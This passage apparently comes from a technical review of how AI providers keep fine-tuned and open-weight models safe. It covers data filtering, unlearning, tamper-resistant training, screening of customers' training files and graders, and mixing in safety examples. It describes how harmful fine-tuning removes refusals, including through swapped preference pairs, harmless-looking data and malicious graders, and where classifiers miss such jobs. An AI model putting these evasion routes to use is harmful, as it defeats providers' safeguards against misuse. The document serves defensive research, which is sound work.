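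OpenAI has said it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data for an open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that OpenAI had hinted at some filtering for GPT-4o too, but that the companies "don't really tell you anything".

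### Finer filters and larger models

Filtering whole documents means either discarding harmless text or keeping a few dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving the rest of biology. In one version, the model reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

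After token removal, the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend in models that process protein sequences: leaving viral proteins out of the training data tended to reduce performance on those proteins more in larger models. This is encouraging for commercial models, which are far larger, although neither study trained models near that size.

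The figure of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, but doesn't directly measure how long a customer would need to teach it. Rathi and Radford found filtering ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. O'Brien and colleagues also found filtering more than ten times as robust as safeguards added after training, so the finer filter's main benefit may be that it preserves more harmless knowledge.

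Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. For medicine, this contradicts the worry that a model ignorant of a subject may not recognise requests it should refuse, so a provider could use filtering and refusal training together.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering comes too late for a model that a provider has already trained. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for another way to get the same resistance, starting with an experiment on imitation. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to give the same outputs as the English-only one, on both languages. The method, called distillation, compares the probabilities that a teacher model and a student model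 give to each possible next token v:

loss = sum over v of p_teacher(v) × log(p_teacher(v) / p_student(v))

The loss is zero when the two models agree exactly. The bilingual model's loss came very close to zero, so in ordinary use it seemed to know no more Korean than its teacher. But when the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same teacher, learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher. All three behaved almost identically before the fine-tuning, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from what its earlier training left in the weights.

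The ideal teacher would be a model trained on perfectly filtered data, which a provider does not have. Lee and colleagues therefore used existing methods to unlearn the unwanted subject, then distilled the resulting model into a new one with random weights. The new model learns from the teacher's outputs, which no longer show the unwanted subject. In tests on Korean and on multiplication and division, the distilled models relearned far more slowly than the unlearned models, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the teacher had been unlearned. RMU, one of the unlearning methods, had worked poorly on the arithmetic task, leaving the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, which it was supposed to retain. The model distilled from it was less resistant to relearning than the others.

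Training a new model is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

With α at 0, the model is unchanged. With α and β both at 1, none of the old weights remain and the method amounts to starting again. Between these extremes, raising α increases resistance but requires more computation, because a more damaged model takes longer to repair. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. But the relearning tests lasted at most 500 steps, so the match may not hold over a run as long as O'Brien and colleagues'.

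The evidence from an existing model is weaker. When Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, with α at 0.25, the model relearned the WMDP material more slowly than after unlearning alone. But its MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and competing methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general performance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. A provider could use more. Many providers already distil large models into cheaper ones, and could unlearn a subject beforehand at little extra cost.

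### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filters miss some documents, and the model learns from them. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposes letting the model learn the dangerous subject but controlling where in the weights it does so. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers directed what it learned from 20 virology-related tokens into a small part of the first eight layers, then deleted that part. After some retraining on virology, the model's loss on dangerous-biology text was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, while its loss on general text had risen by only 0.032.

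Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed this into selective gradient masking in work connected with Anthropic's fellowship programme. They trained a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to keep biology out of it. In every layer, they reserved a small part of the weights for biology. Training then depended on the label of each article:

- For articles labelled as biology, the software computed the gradient as usual but applied it only to the reserved weights.
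- For a tenth of the other articles, it switched the reserved weights off, so that the model learned to manage without them.
- For the rest, it trained all the weights normally.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

The method can cope with unlabelled biology because of the last group. Once the reserved weights have begun to hold a subject, other text on that subject mostly changes those weights, even if it is unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a bilingual model, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. This percentage was smaller in larger models, though the largest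 in this test had only 64 million weights.

On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than either of two filters at the same level of general knowledge. It made training about 5% less efficient. A provider also gets two models from one training run, and could reserve the complete one for trusted users such as medical researchers. But the models tested were too small for benchmarks like WMDP, so the only measure was how well they predicted biology text. Like filtering, the method probably can't stop a model from using facts in the prompt.

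### Training against future tampering

In tamper-resistant training, the provider leaves the capability in the model but tries to adjust the weights so that harmful fine-tuning makes little progress. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen such defences, twelve of them published since 2025.

Vaccine, from 2024, trains the model to refuse while disturbing its internal activity, so that the refusals survive similar disturbances later. It belongs to a family of defences with roughly this loss, where w stands for the weights:

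loss = highest alignment loss under any disturbance up to a set size + λ × capability loss(w)

The alignment loss covers both refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones. The second term, weighted by λ, further protects the model's ordinary abilities.

Booster simulates a harmful customer during training. It takes one gradient step on harmful examples, which gives trial weights w′, and penalises the progress that this step made:

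loss = alignment loss(w) + λ × (harmful loss(w) − harmful loss(w′))

If the trial step lowers the harmful loss from 5.0 to 4.6, the penalty is 0.4 times λ. Training therefore favors weights from which such a step lowers the harmful loss very little. TAR simulates fine-tuning runs of several steps and adjusts the starting weights so that the safeguard still works at points during the run. Its developers tested it against at most 500 steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it needs a lot of compute and is delicate, and because other teams had found that it made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

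A few defences instead try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. CTRAP simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model so that, after such a step, it answers ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, in the hope that undoing this will also damage its ability to follow instructions.

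### What happened when the training continued

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defences: Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, SDD, VAA and SAM-unlearning. The last two train the model to withstand small changes to its weights. The researchers applied each defence to four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned every model on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. At 21 points during fine-tuning, they measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 and capability as average accuracy on four general tests.

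In all 72 runs with a defence, the model ended up more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528. The table gives other results at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
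| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3-8B | peak 0.363, final 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr-7B | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

VAA on Zephyr was the one clear success, but the defence had already made the model much less useful than the undefended Zephyr, which had a capability of 0.664. Qwen3 with VAA became more harmful but lost much of its general ability, which would make it less useful to someone with bad intentions. Llama 2 with Vaccine became more harmful and more capable.

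Zloczower and colleagues argue that each defence is designed for only a limited version of the customer's fine-tuning. One protects against disturbances up to a certain size, another protects against a short simulated run, and a third relies on a trained link between harmful and ordinary behaviour. Nothing maintains the protection after the provider has finished, so further training eventually moves the weights out of the region where it applies. Training the defence for longer doesn't solve this, because the customer chooses the length of the attack afterwards.

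The results are consistent with this account but don't confirm it. If the defended models had been on a plateau, harmfulness should have stayed low for longer than in the undefended ones. In most runs, it rose within the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model. Many of the defences may have provided little delay to begin with. The researchers didn't measure where the weights had moved, and they ran each combination only once.

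The six methods did not include TAR, although Booster and CTRAP also simulate an attack. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier work in which TAR's reported resistance failed under modest changes to the test. They adapted SAM-unlearning from removing biology knowledge to suppressing harmful answers, so its result here is weak evidence of how well it protects against relearning. The whole experiment measured whether models would give harmful answers, not whether removed knowledge returned.

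Unlike the provider in this experiment, who gives away the weights, a hosted provider can limit the number of steps in a fine-tuning job. But if customers can start a new job from an earlier tuned model, as OpenAI allows, a limit on each job doesn't limit the total number of steps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests training against a wider variety of tampering, and running these methods for much longer or during pretraining.

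### When relearning costs as much as teaching

Training steps are a poor unit for comparing these results. Each step in O'Brien and colleagues' test used about 30,000 tokens, while each step in Shilov and colleagues' used 260,000 tokens of biology text and 260,000 of other text. O'Brien and colleagues' test had 29 times as many steps as Shilov and colleagues' longest relearning run, but only about three times as many tokens on the removed subject. In the table below, the first four rows come from Shilov and colleagues and show how much training a model needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting biology text. The last row comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who measured test scores instead.

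| Safeguard | Weights in the model | Steps | Tokens on the subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 254 million | 50 | 13 million | Fully recovered |
| Filter, biology only | 254 million | 325 | 85 million | Fully recovered |
| Filter, biology and related subjects | 254 million | 350 | 92 million | Fully recovered |
| Selective gradient masking | 254 million | 350 | 92 million | Fully recovered |
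| *Deep Ignorance* filter | 6.9 billion | 10,000 | 305 million | Still below the unfiltered model |

The filtered models are the baseline because they never trained on the biology articles. The RMU model needed only about 15% as many fine-tuning tokens to recover the knowledge as the model with the weaker filter, so most of the knowledge must have survived RMU. The model trained with selective gradient masking needed as many tokens as the model with the stricter filter, which suggests that deleting the reserved weights left little to recover.

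Relearning a removed subject can take as much training as teaching it the first time and still take far less than training a whole model, because the rest of the training doesn't have to be repeated. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, or about 137 million. The filtered models caught up after fewer biology tokens than that, probably because they had already learned English and some neighbouring science. Even with the other text mixed in, the longest relearning run used about 5% as many tokens as the original training.

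A provider may be able to make a removed capability harder to learn than it would be for a model that was never taught it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and also ran gradient ascent on medical text at intervals during pretraining. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way then needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to reach the unfiltered model's loss as a model trained with filtering alone. Gradient ascent probably left the weights in a state from which medicine is hard to learn. It may have also removed some knowledge learned from medical text that the filter missed, but that seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

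*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a reason to distrust this kind of resistance. Two models can give the same outputs and contain the same information but learn at different speeds. Suppose a model's output is a × b. The output is 1 both when a = 1 and b = 1 and when a = 10 and b = 0.1. The effect of a small gradient step on the output is proportional to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the second model learns about 50 times as fast.

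The researchers reproduced the apparent tamper resistance of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model by using a little compute to change how an unfiltered model's weights represented the same calculations. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance of its own. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that knowledge is missing. Deeb and Roger's proposed standard for unlearning, zero mutual information between the weights and a fact, also doesn't guarantee that the fact will be slow to learn.

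Despite this objection, a filtered model still lacks the filtered-out facts. The main evidence is that the researchers left them out of its training data, and low test scores support this. Customers of a hosted service also can't rearrange the weights, so slow learning offers some practical protection. The provider should still measure how slowly the model learns under the training method its service uses, and measure again whenever that method changes.

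If a model never learned a subject because its training data was filtered, a customer would still have to upload material about that subject to teach it, and the provider can look for that material in the file.

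## Screening customers' training data

A provider's earliest chance to stop a harmful job is to screen the customer's file before training. After the upload, a data classifier (a model that labels training examples as acceptable or harmful) scores each example. A rule combines the scores into one decision about the whole file, and the provider then starts training or rejects the job, sometimes without giving reasons.

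### What the companies document

When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it announced that training data would pass through its Moderation API, a classifier any developer can use, and a second system powered by GPT-4 (*GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*). According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation information for developers*, the current version of the public classifier returns an overall verdict, plus a yes or no and a score for each category of harm.

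According to OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, the company screens test files as well as training files, and a customer can reuse a file that has passed without waiting again. The guide gives no threshold for training data. In the rejection message, which many customers have posted online, OpenAI says that the file either contains "too many examples" that violate the usage policies or tries to create outputs that violate them. "Too many" implies that the company tolerates a few, but the message doesn't specify how many.

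Microsoft checks the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and its *Content filter severity levels* lists the severity levels as safe, low, medium and high. If a job fails because something is above the set level, the customer gets a message naming the categories and isn't charged. Microsoft doesn't publish what that level is. Read literally, its description means that one example above the level stops the job. Microsoft's *Transparency note* says that customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have customized the filters on a deployed model.

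None of the four categories covers biology, chemistry or computer security. A virology paper is neither violent nor hateful, so Microsoft's check, as documented, is poorly suited to detecting material that would teach a filtered model dangerous biology.

Amazon sells access to other companies' models, including Anthropic's, through its Bedrock platform. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error for tuning jobs that "automated tests" flag as potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's licence terms. The suggested remedy is to check the data against Anthropic's usage policies and contact support if the error persists. The error message gives no threshold, category or line number. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes more general monitoring of inputs and outputs, but also gives no threshold for tuning data.

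Google's documentation is the least informative about harmful content. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists the steps from choosing a file to testing the tuned model, without including a content check. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* describes safety classifiers, but in connection with customers' prompts. Google may still screen tuning files without describing it, but it publishes no threshold. It does report which examples it has dropped from a file, with a reason for each one listed. Google Cloud's example reasons are technical, such as too many tokens or an invalid image. This kind of report would also work well for a safety check.

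### The arithmetic of a file rule

Even an accurate classifier makes mistakes, and a large file gives it many chances to make one. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless examples, and that each mistake is independent of the others. For a harmless file of n examples,

chance of no false flags = 0.999ⁿ

In a harmless file of 10,000 examples, the classifier flags ten on average, and the chance that it flags none is about one in 22,000. A provider that rejects a file on a single flag would therefore reject almost every such file. The table shows the share of harmless files that this rule and two more tolerant ones would reject. It ends at 50,000 examples because that is OpenAI's limit for reinforcement fine-tuning.

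| Examples in the file | Average false flags | Reject on any flag | Reject above 20 flags | Reject above 0.2% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | almost none | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | almost none | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 50,000 | 50 | almost all | almost all | almost none |

A fixed limit on the number of flagged examples is too lenient for small files. It would pass a file of ten examples even if the classifier flagged all ten, and in Qi and colleagues' experiment, ten openly harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

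The percentage rule avoids that problem but lets some harmful examples through in large files. For example, if a file of 10,000 examples contained ten harmful ones and the classifier recognised 90% of harmful examples, the classifier would raise about 19 flags on average, ten false and nine correct. The file would stay within the limit of 20 about two times in three. Ten harmful examples among thousands of harmless ones may do less damage than ten alone, but the provider can't tell how much less from the number of flags.

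A provider could instead delete the flagged examples and train on the rest. An honest customer with 10,000 examples would lose about ten, which usually wouldn't matter. Harmful examples that the classifier missed would remain, as they would under any rule.

The classifier's mistakes probably cluster by subject, so some lawful uses can be practically impossible even when the overall false positive rate is excellent. Suppose 99 customers in every hundred write about parcels and never trigger a false flag, while one works with violent film scripts and has 10% of the examples flagged. The average is still 0.1%, but the strictest rule now rejects only one harmless file in a hundred, fewer than if mistakes were independent. However, the customer with the film scripts will be rejected every time, even with a tolerance of 0.2%.

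### Rejected files

Developers' complaints fit this pattern. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an academic who studied political discourse couldn't tune GPT-4o mini on examples that included some crude language, though the same task had worked with GPT-3.5. The academic then tried SemEval 2018, a public set of Twitter posts that researchers use to test whether a model can recognise a writer's stance, and OpenAI rejected that too. Another user had the same trouble with election campaign emails. In a separate thread, *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, the complaint came from a user who wanted to build a therapy assistant.

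Several of these developers had first cleaned their data with OpenAI's public classifier. One removed the 17 examples out of 900 that it flagged, but the file still failed. *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files* and *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describe much the same experience, and the latter raises the possibility that OpenAI applied a hidden threshold to the file as a whole. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer set the public classifier to flag anything scoring above 0.001 and found nothing. The developer could fine-tune GPT-3.5 on the file, but not GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o.

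OpenAI had said in 2023 that it also used a second system, so data that passed the public tool could still be rejected. Its support staff nevertheless advised the academic to check the data with the public tool. Another user in the thread reported the opposite mismatch, in which some examples that the public tool flagged had passed the tuning check. Either OpenAI's tolerance for a few violations or a difference between the two classifiers could explain this.

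Microsoft's customers report similar problems. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes a file of film and television dialogue that failed for violence after Cohen had cleaned it with OpenAI's tool. Cohen's script set a strict cut-off of 0.001 but never used it, so it removed only the conversations that the tool flagged by default. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) reports a message that read "violence (70)". Ayala's organisation was building a classifier and needed the violent examples. Microsoft had already allowed the organisation to modify the filters on its deployed models, but that permission didn't cover the training check.

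These posts are good evidence that false positives occur. The SemEval case is the strongest, since the data are public and recognising a writer's stance is an ordinary research task, although some of the posts in the dataset may well be offensive. In most of the other cases, only the customer and the provider have seen the file. The customers' posts can't show how often harmless files fail, because customers whose jobs succeed have no reason to write, and the companies don't publish the number of jobs they reject. Some rejections may also have been temporary faults. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, which concerns OpenAI's later test of the tuned model, someone replied that the company had rolled out a fix.

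Customers whose training data is rejected mostly ask for line numbers. *Fine tuning is almost impossible* describes testing entries one at a time to find the cause of a rejection. Detailed reasons would save honest customers that work, but would also show dishonest ones what the classifier recognises. Microsoft's messages are a compromise. They name the category and sometimes give a count, but 70 violent examples are still hard to find in a large file without line numbers. A provider could give more detail to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

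### Content and effect

Better classifiers would reduce these errors, but they would still check the text of each example, while the harm depends on how training on the whole file changes a particular model. Training on the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues selected using gradients did severe damage, even though the examples contained nothing harmful, so a content classifier that passed them would be working correctly.

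The same text can also have different effects. Preference tuning makes a harmful answer less likely if it is the rejected one of a pair, but a customer can reverse that effect by swapping the two answers, without changing a word of the text. Refusal examples also contain harmful requests, so a classifier that checks only requests would reject the examples that Qi and colleagues added to Alpaca to reduce the loss of safety.

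A training file's effect also depends on the base model and on settings such as the learning rate. OpenAI lets customers reuse a screened file, which is reasonable when the screen checks content, because the content doesn't change between jobs. A screen that predicts the file's effect would have to be rerun for each new base model, and perhaps for each learning rate.

Research has also found harmful tuning jobs in which every example passes inspection on its own. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) therefore audits the whole job.

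Checking the content of a customer's file is most useful when the provider removed a capability by filtering the pretraining data, because the file then has to supply the missing facts. A file can restore a capability suppressed by unlearning or refusal training without containing those facts.

Screening tuning files by subject will flag legitimate customers, even when the model itself was filtered. O'Brien and colleagues could use a word list that mostly flagged harmless documents because losing that text barely affected their models. If the same list flagged a vaccine company's tuning file, the company would lose the whole fine-tuning job.

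### Estimating the effect before training

The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to train the model with and without it, then compare the safety of the two resulting models. Testing every example in a file of 10,000 this way would take 10,001 training runs, so researchers estimate the difference from gradients instead.

*GradShield* (2026), a method intended partly for providers of fine-tuning APIs, begins with a set of safety test prompts and a score for how safely the model responds to them. The score has to be a smooth function of the weights, so that it has a gradient. If a higher score means a safer model, the gradient-overlap formula gives

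change in safety score ≈ −η (g_example · g_safety)

where η is again the learning rate, g_example comes from one training example and g_safety from the safety score. *GradShield* calculates this product for every example and removes those that it expects to do the most harm.

The method assumes the provider has a reliable safety evaluation. If the test prompts are all about insults and threats, an example that weakens refusals on biology may get a harmless score. The formula also describes only one small training step, so an example with a harmless score may still do damage over a whole fine-tuning job.

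In the largest test, Reddy and colleagues removed a fifth of Tulu 3, nearly 188,000 examples. Their method worked better than He and colleagues' earlier one, but it lowered the success rate of attacks by at most 22% in relative terms, which is a modest benefit for losing so much data. At that rate, a customer with 500 carefully written examples would lose 100, most of them probably harmless, and might reasonably object.

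Gradients also take a lot of computation. Calculating the gradient for an example usually takes about twice as much computation as running the model on it, so scoring a file once takes roughly as much as one epoch of training. For a job like that of Good Vibes, which trained for two epochs, the check would add about half to the computation. Reddy and colleagues reduced the computation by calculating gradients only for the last four blocks of the model, a block being one of the repeated groups of layers that process the text in turn. In a model with 32 blocks, such as Llama-3.1-8B, this lowers the computation needed to score an example from about 3 units to 1 + 2 × 4/32 = 1.25, where one unit is a single run of the model. This let them score about a million examples. The provider can calculate the safety gradient once for each base model and reuse it for every customer.

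*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) screens training data without computing gradients. It compares the model's internal activity on each training example with its activity on two reference collections, one safe and one unsafe, and filters out examples that look more like the unsafe one. This only requires running the model, which takes about a third of the computation of a full gradient. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the paper reports that the method also worked on three other models. The researchers measured harm by using Llama Guard 3 to judge answers to three sets of harmful requests, one of which concentrates on malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation because tuned models do especially badly on them. Internal activity is less directly connected to the outcome of training than a gradient is. Similar activity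 suggests that two examples will change the model in similar ways, whereas the gradient describes the change itself, at least for the first step.

Both approaches still score each example separately. A language model could instead read the file, or a summary of it, and judge what the job as a whole would teach, which could reveal a pattern that no single example shows. The cost depends on how much the model reads, and reading only a sample misses rare examples. If ten of 10,000 examples are harmful, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including any of them, so the provider would still need a classifier for the full file. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* describes an auditing agent that can inspect the data and also question the models before and after training. The paper says that harmless jobs with subtle, unintended losses of safety remain a challenge, and the files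 for those jobs contain the fewest visible signs of a problem.

### Prompts and graders

Reinforcement fine-tuning makes screening harder because the model learns from answers it writes during training, which aren't in the customer's file. The customer's grader determines what the model learns from them. If Good Vibes used its warmth grader for this kind of training but subtracted each score from the maximum, the same prompts would teach the model to be curt. A classifier that read only the prompts couldn't distinguish this job from one that used the original scores.

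Some graders are easier to inspect than others. Microsoft offers several kinds:

- A text comparison checks the answer against a reference answer in the customer's file, which a data classifier can read.
- A model grader follows written instructions, which a classifier can also read.
- A code grader runs the customer's own Python program, so a reviewer has to work out what the program rewards.
- An endpoint grader, still in private preview, sends the answer to a remote service for scoring. If the customer runs that service, the provider sees the scores but not the rule behind them.

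A customer can also combine graders with a formula. The formula may subtract one grader's score from another's, so a reviewer has to read it together with the graders.

Microsoft limits each Python grader to 256 kilobytes of code, two minutes of running time and no network access. These limits protect the platform's computers but do not prevent a grader from rewarding harmful answers. Microsoft's guide describes no safety check on what a grader rewards. OpenAI's guide describes screening of training and test files but not of graders.

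*OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a user's account on the Alignment Forum, reports that moderation is on by default for RL fine-tuning jobs and that OpenAI might switch it off for some safety research. The user's smallest job, with 14 training prompts and 6 validation prompts, took two hours. The user estimated that it would have taken about 20 minutes without start-up, data validation and final policy tests. Screening accounts for only part of the difference, but such delays matter more for small jobs. OpenAI doesn't charge customers for the time spent on validation and safety tests, so it would have to pay for a more expensive check itself.

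A provider can recover some of the missing information by inspecting answers as the model produces them. OpenAI already collects prompts, sampled answers and grader scores at each validation step so that customers can follow their progress. The provider could run a classifier on the highest-scoring answers and stop the job if many were harmful. This would work even with an endpoint grader, because the provider would check which answers score well and wouldn't need to know how the grader scores them. It wouldn't detect a gradual loss of refusals on subjects the customer's prompts don't cover.

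## Protecting safety behaviour during and after training

Training on harmless-looking examples can weaken a model's refusals, and screening the file can't prevent this. But a provider that runs the training can also add its own examples, restrict how the weights change, and repair the tuned model before the customer uses it. Unlike with defences built into the base model, the provider can apply these measures in every job, so a customer can't remove them just by training for longer.

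### Adding safety examples

The simplest measure is to mix harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, into the customer's data. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that providers could make such examples a mandatory part of every job. The model then trains on

total loss = task loss + λ × safety loss

The task loss comes from the customer's examples and the safety loss from the provider's. In practice, the provider sets λ by choosing the proportion of safety examples in the training data. If that proportion is r, λ is r/(1 − r), so 10% gives a λ of 0.11 and 30% gives 0.43.

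A larger λ harms the customer's task performance most when the customer's and provider's examples disagree about the same prompts. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* that, under idealised conditions, the extra task loss is at most λ times a measure of that disagreement. Suppose a security firm wants the model to explain a piece of malware, while the provider's examples refuse the same request. If the prompt is equally common in both sets, the total loss is lowest when the model gives the firm's answer with probability 1/(1 + λ), which is 90% when safety examples make up 10% of the data and 70% when they make up 30%. A firm that fine-tunes the model to write about parcels has no such conflict, so in theory it has no extra task loss.

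In experiments on Llama-2-7B, Chen, Shen and colleagues found that task loss rose with λ. It rose least when the customer's data was code, which had little in common with the other examples. However, they used general instructions as a stand-in for safety data and didn't report accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy while varying the weight on a refusal loss, but they applied that loss when preparing the base model, not during the customer's training. Accuracy on school mathematics after tuning was 13.83% with no refusal loss, 15.07% with a weight of 0.05 and 13.80% with a weight of 0.5.

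Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, tested a 10% share of safety examples with entirely harmless customer data. They had each model write harmful requests in 38 areas and answer them, then replaced any answer that a classifier judged unsafe with a refusal. They compared these examples with two public safety datasets, AEGIS and BeaverTails, on five tasks, including mathematics and medical questions. The table gives average harmful-response rates in per cent, and its last column gives average task accuracy without safety examples and with the model's own.

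| Model | Before tuning | Customer data only | With BeaverTails | With AEGIS | With own examples | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 14.01 | 2.53 | 0.50 | 59.7% → 59.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.73 | 6.28 | 31.60 | 3.62 | 0.58 | 64.8% → 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.39 | 16.41 | 42.21 | 11.78 | 10.70 | 71.7% → 71.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.25 | 45.54 | 43.42 | 12.81 | 13.68 | 60.6% → 57.4% |

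Three models lost only about 0.2 points of accuracy. Mistral lost 3.2 points, more than half of them on one task where repeated runs varied widely. Some of the loss may have occurred because the total number of examples was fixed, so each safety example replaced one of the customer's.

Adding poor safety data to the customer's data did more damage than adding none. Fine-tuning Llama 3 with BeaverTails mixed in made it five times as harmful as fine-tuning on the customer's data alone, even though the researchers had removed the answers labelled unsafe. OLMo 2 was the only one of the four models whose original safety data were public, and mixing those in gave a harmfulness rate of 0.60%, about as good as using the model's own examples. A provider is better placed than an outside researcher to use this method, since it has the data from its own refusal training.

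More safety data didn't always help. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of safety data from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on one set of requests after mathematics training rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They suspect that the extra examples add noise. Another possibility is that they ran short of corrected answers, which usually made up less than a tenth of the generated data but accounted for most of the benefit. Without filtering or correction, the same method left the rate at 5.91%.

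The classifier that chose which answers to correct also scored the final test, so part of the improvement may reflect its biases. In one case, the researchers treated it as a failure when Llama 3 agreed to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. Training a model to refuse such requests lowers its harmful-response rate but makes it less useful to novelists, and neither that rate nor accuracy on the five tasks would measure that loss. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that too many safety examples can make a model refuse harmless requests.

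Results also vary with the customer's task. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) describes tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on school mathematics for six epochs while adding one pass through 2,483 safety examples. This brought the harmful-response rate to nearly zero on two sets of requests, although safety examples made up only about one in 19 training examples. In *DataRx*'s experiments, however, random mixing gave highly inconsistent results.

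Adding safety examples to the customer's training data worked worst when the unwanted behaviour was something other than answering openly harmful requests. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes training on examples that were appropriate in a research setting but made four models misbehave in privacy-sensitive ones. Adding up to four times as many general safety examples as customer examples didn't reliably prevent this. General refusals probably teach a model little about when behaviour that suits researchers is inappropriate.

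### Limiting how the weights change

A provider can instead keep the tuned model close to the base model. Chen, Shen and colleagues write this as

total loss = task loss + λ × ‖w − w₀‖²

where w₀ stands for the base model's weights and w for the weights during training. If moving the weights by one unit raises the safety loss by at most L, then moving them by a distance ε raises it by at most L × ε. This needs no safety data, but it restricts useful changes as much as harmful ones. In their experiments, it held back learning of the customer's task more than mixing in other examples did.

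A more selective version limits how much fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of each answer, where shallow refusals are decided, and leaves the rest free to change. In the experiment on Llama-2-7b-Chat described earlier, this prevented most of the damage from harmful examples when combined with a gradual start to training. But a customer like Good Vibes, which wants a cheerful opening, would be trying to change the same tokens the provider is protecting.

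Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, correct the update after training. For each layer, they subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of the aligned one. With Llama 2, for example, they subtract the pretrained version from the chat version. The difference, V, shows the directions in which assistant training moved the weights. The method then takes three steps:

1. It projects the customer's LoRA update onto those directions, which keeps the part that lies along them and drops the rest.
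2. It measures the cosine similarity between the original update and the projected one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.
3. If the similarity is below a threshold, it replaces the layer's update with the projected one.

Suppose V points along (1, 0) and a layer's update is (1, 4). The update's projection onto V is (1, 0), and the similarity between the two is 0.24. This is below a threshold of 0.35, so the method keeps only the projection. An update of (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.6, so the method keeps all of it.

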